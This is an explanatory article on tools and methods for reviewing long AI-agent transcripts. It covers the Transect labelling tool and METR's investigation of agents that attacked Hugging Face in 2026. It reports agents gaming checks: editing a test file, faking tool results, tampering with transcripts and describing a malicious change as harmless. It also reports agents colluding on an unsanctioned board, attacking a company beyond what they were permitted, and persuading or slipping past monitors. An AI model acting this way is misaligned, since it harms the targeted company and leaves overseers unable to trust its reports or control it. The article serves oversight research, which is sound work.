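5. **Render.** It produces a report that places everything on one timeline. The reader can go from any label or event to the turns behind it.

Unless the evaluator specifies which attempts to analyse, Transect analyses only the earliest successful one. This default may suit someone who wants to know how an agent solved a task, but it could mislead an overseer because the report could leave out an attempt in which the agent caused damage.

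The judges must describe the agent using labels that the evaluator supplies and defines, such as "Debugging" or "Hypothesising". The evaluator should settle this list before comparing runs. The built-in scanners add "none of the above" so that judges don't have to choose a wrong category. A fixed list makes runs comparable and prevents some distortions, since no judge can write "fixed the tests". But it can also hide an event behind a correct label. Step 23 of the postage run, for example, would probably count as "Debugging". An evaluator who anticipated this could add a structural scanner that lists every edit to a test file, which would report step 23 without any model having to recognise its importance.

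Judges may also see very little of each turn. By default, the built-in scanner that divides a run into phases gives them at most 300 characters from the agent's message and 300 from its reasoning. A judge might never see an admission in the fifth paragraph of the reasoning, though evaluators can raise the limit.

After the labelling, a model writes a headline and a short summary for each phase. Like any rewritten summary, this prose can soften or omit things. Transect's reliability measures cover the labels, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement on a label is no evidence that the prose beneath it is accurate.

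### What the timeline revealed about a research project

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to do original research. The agent received a brief drawn from a complete but unpublished paper by human researchers. It had to find a way to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when changes in incoming data would make a certain type of model less accurate. It then had to write a paper good enough for a machine learning conference. A human operator helped with practical problems but didn't direct the research.

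The main agent, called the orchestrator, launched 79 sub-agents, received 57 messages from the operator and went through eight context compactions. Together the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work.

The timeline begins with a long stretch of setting up permissions and tools, when the operator often had to help. In the middle, the agents built benchmarks, tested methods and tried to disprove their own results. The last part is mostly writing and reviewing the manuscript. The table shows how the 14.5 million tokens, which include both new input and output, were distributed.

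| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing their own manuscript | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Developing ideas for a solution | 0.02 million | 0.2% |
| Everything else | about 1.6 million | 11% |

A reader of the finished paper could not have guessed this. The labels show a similar pattern. Of the orchestrator's 580 outputs, the judge labelled 56 as reflecting, 27 as interpreting evidence, two as hypothesising and none as designing an analysis.

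Pilditch and colleagues suggest that either the agent formed few hypotheses or the scanner missed them because it gives each output a single main label. For the second explanation to hold, the scanner would have to have missed a great many. Even if it caught only one hypothesising output in ten, the true number would be about 20, still under 4% of the total.

A bigger gap is that these activity labels apply to the orchestrator, while sub-agents did most of the work. The report labels each sub-agent by what the orchestrator asked it to do, which may differ from what it did. In both outputs labelled as hypothesising, the orchestrator was handing theoretical work to a sub-agent, so some of the missing thought may have taken place in sub-agents, which the activity labels don't cover.

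The people who ran the original evaluation had also noticed that agents wrote thorough papers on negative results rather than papers with new ideas. This supports the timeline, although two of Transect's developers had worked on that evaluation.

In one of the more troubling results, which hardly depends on a model's judgement, the researchers could not confirm 18 of the paper's 46 references in public registries. For the human paper, they could not confirm 4 of 69. A missing entry doesn't prove that an agent invented the reference, but it gives a reviewer a short list to check. A conventional summary could truthfully have reported that the agents wrote a paper with 46 references and reviewed it extensively, without mentioning that some references could not be confirmed.

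This was a single run, so it can't establish how such agents usually spend their effort or why. It was also a demonstration by the tool's developers, who didn't measure how much time the report saves a reviewer or what a reviewer would miss by relying on it.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the 580 outputs five times, and all five labels matched for 474 of them (82%). This percentage measures how consistently one model applies the labels, not whether the labels are accurate.

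Suppose that when the agent expresses a new idea as code, the judge mislabels it "Research engineering" 98% of the time. All five labels will then be wrong in the same way in 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of such cases. If the judge instead made unrelated errors 20% of the time, all five labels would be wrong in only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of cases. The evaluator can't tell from high agreement alone which of these situations they are in.

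In this study, the same model powered both the agent and its judge, so the two may have shared assumptions about what counts as a hypothesis. Transect can use several different models as judges instead. Labels on which they disagree would need attention, but the models could still agree because they made the same mistake.

When the tool uses a single judge model, it can have a verifier model review labels with low confidence or agreement, plus a random selection of others. The verifier sees the earlier answer, so its review is not independent. The tool's report displays a warning when the average agreement of repeated judgements is below 80% or above 95%. Very high agreement may mean that the judge responds to a label's name and ignores its definition. Evaluators can test for this by replacing the names with neutral codes, keeping the definitions, and comparing the results.

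None of these checks can establish that the labels are right. To establish that, experts would have to label a sample of the outputs without seeing the judge's answers. Researchers could then calculate how often the judge misses each activity and how often it wrongly reports one. Pilditch and colleagues say this too, and they don't claim to have done such expert labelling for this run.

Pilditch and colleagues also compare Transect with Docent, a tool from the organisation Transluce in which model assistants help people explore transcripts interactively. Docent seems better suited to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, because they can use each answer to choose the next question. But two people may ask different questions and reach different findings. Transect makes an analysis easier to repeat, but someone has to define the relevant behaviour first. Pilditch and colleagues don't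 report testing both tools on the same runs, and they are not neutral because they developed Transect.

### The record of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

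Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts had averaged one million tokens, one person would have needed about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute with its models, fast enough to process that amount in under four minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access and took no payment.

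Before they could summarize the record, they had to check whether they had all of it, and at first they did not. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, they took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, but found the writer of only 3 of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

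For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcripts of agents that had used the message board. An analysis agent then traced 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely writer of another six. METR concluded that the new set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity in that period, and slightly over 90% of the activity itself.

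Tracing messages is a good test of completeness because it starts from a separate record and looks for what is missing. The larger set of transcripts also changed the findings, so even a perfect summary of the first 285 could have misled readers. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also discovered that agents had faked some of the tool results in their own transcripts.

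### How the investigators condensed the material

METR gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed sub-agents of their own. For the transcripts, the process combined extraction with summarising:

1. The investigators chose a behaviour to look for, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript, one context window at a time, and listed the most relevant entries. It explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
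3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and looked up the context in some of the transcripts.
4. That agent wrote one or more documents with its conclusions and the most notable examples.
5. The investigators read these documents, or parts of them, and checked what they could against the transcripts.

They did this for 12 behaviours across the full set. For the message board, programs first sorted entries by their form, for example into questions, results and pieces of files. GPT-5.6 Sol then picked out the most important messages each agent had written or read and summarised them in context. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned them to projects. METR merged two of the categories because Terra was too unreliable at telling them apart.

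The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves. They also read parts of many transcripts, but an analysis agent had usually chosen the passages. OpenAI's researchers pointed out some others, and a few were chosen at random. The agents' analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, so even the condensed material was too long to read in full. METR admits that its staff didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several searches, including the ones on large joint projects and on how agents organised themselves into teams.

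The investigators were working under pressure and had to rely on the agents for much of what they concluded, even though they knew the risks of using summaries and had access to the originals.

### Errors, faked results and redactions

METR lists several errors by its analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Many of the claims from an open-ended search for interesting behaviour did not hold up.

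Other errors were in emphasis. An agent in the incident had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This looks like the persuasion that seemed to mislead monitors in the experiments, but here it affected the account people received.

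GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected lying. The investigators could not have used the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Using a model from another company would have reduced the worry about shared loyalties or blind spots, though OpenAI might have objected to sending it the transcripts.

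These searches are better at showing that a behavior was common than that it never happened. If hundreds of agents do something, a search that misses a third of cases will still find many, but one missed case is enough to make a claim that something never happened false. METR reports that no agent tried to alert a human, based on a search that returned only ten possible cases of agents considering it, some of them false alarms. This is strong evidence that agents rarely considered alerting a human, but weaker evidence that none tried, because a similar search for tampering missed at least one agent that the investigators already knew had tampered with its transcript.

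No summariser can solve the problem of tampering. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that agents had faked. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot. Checking a summary against its source works only if the source is sound. A verifier would mark a faked result as supported because it appears in the log.

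METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. It also says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without the agents, which is hard to dispute given how long the reading would have taken.

The public sees even less of the material. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.
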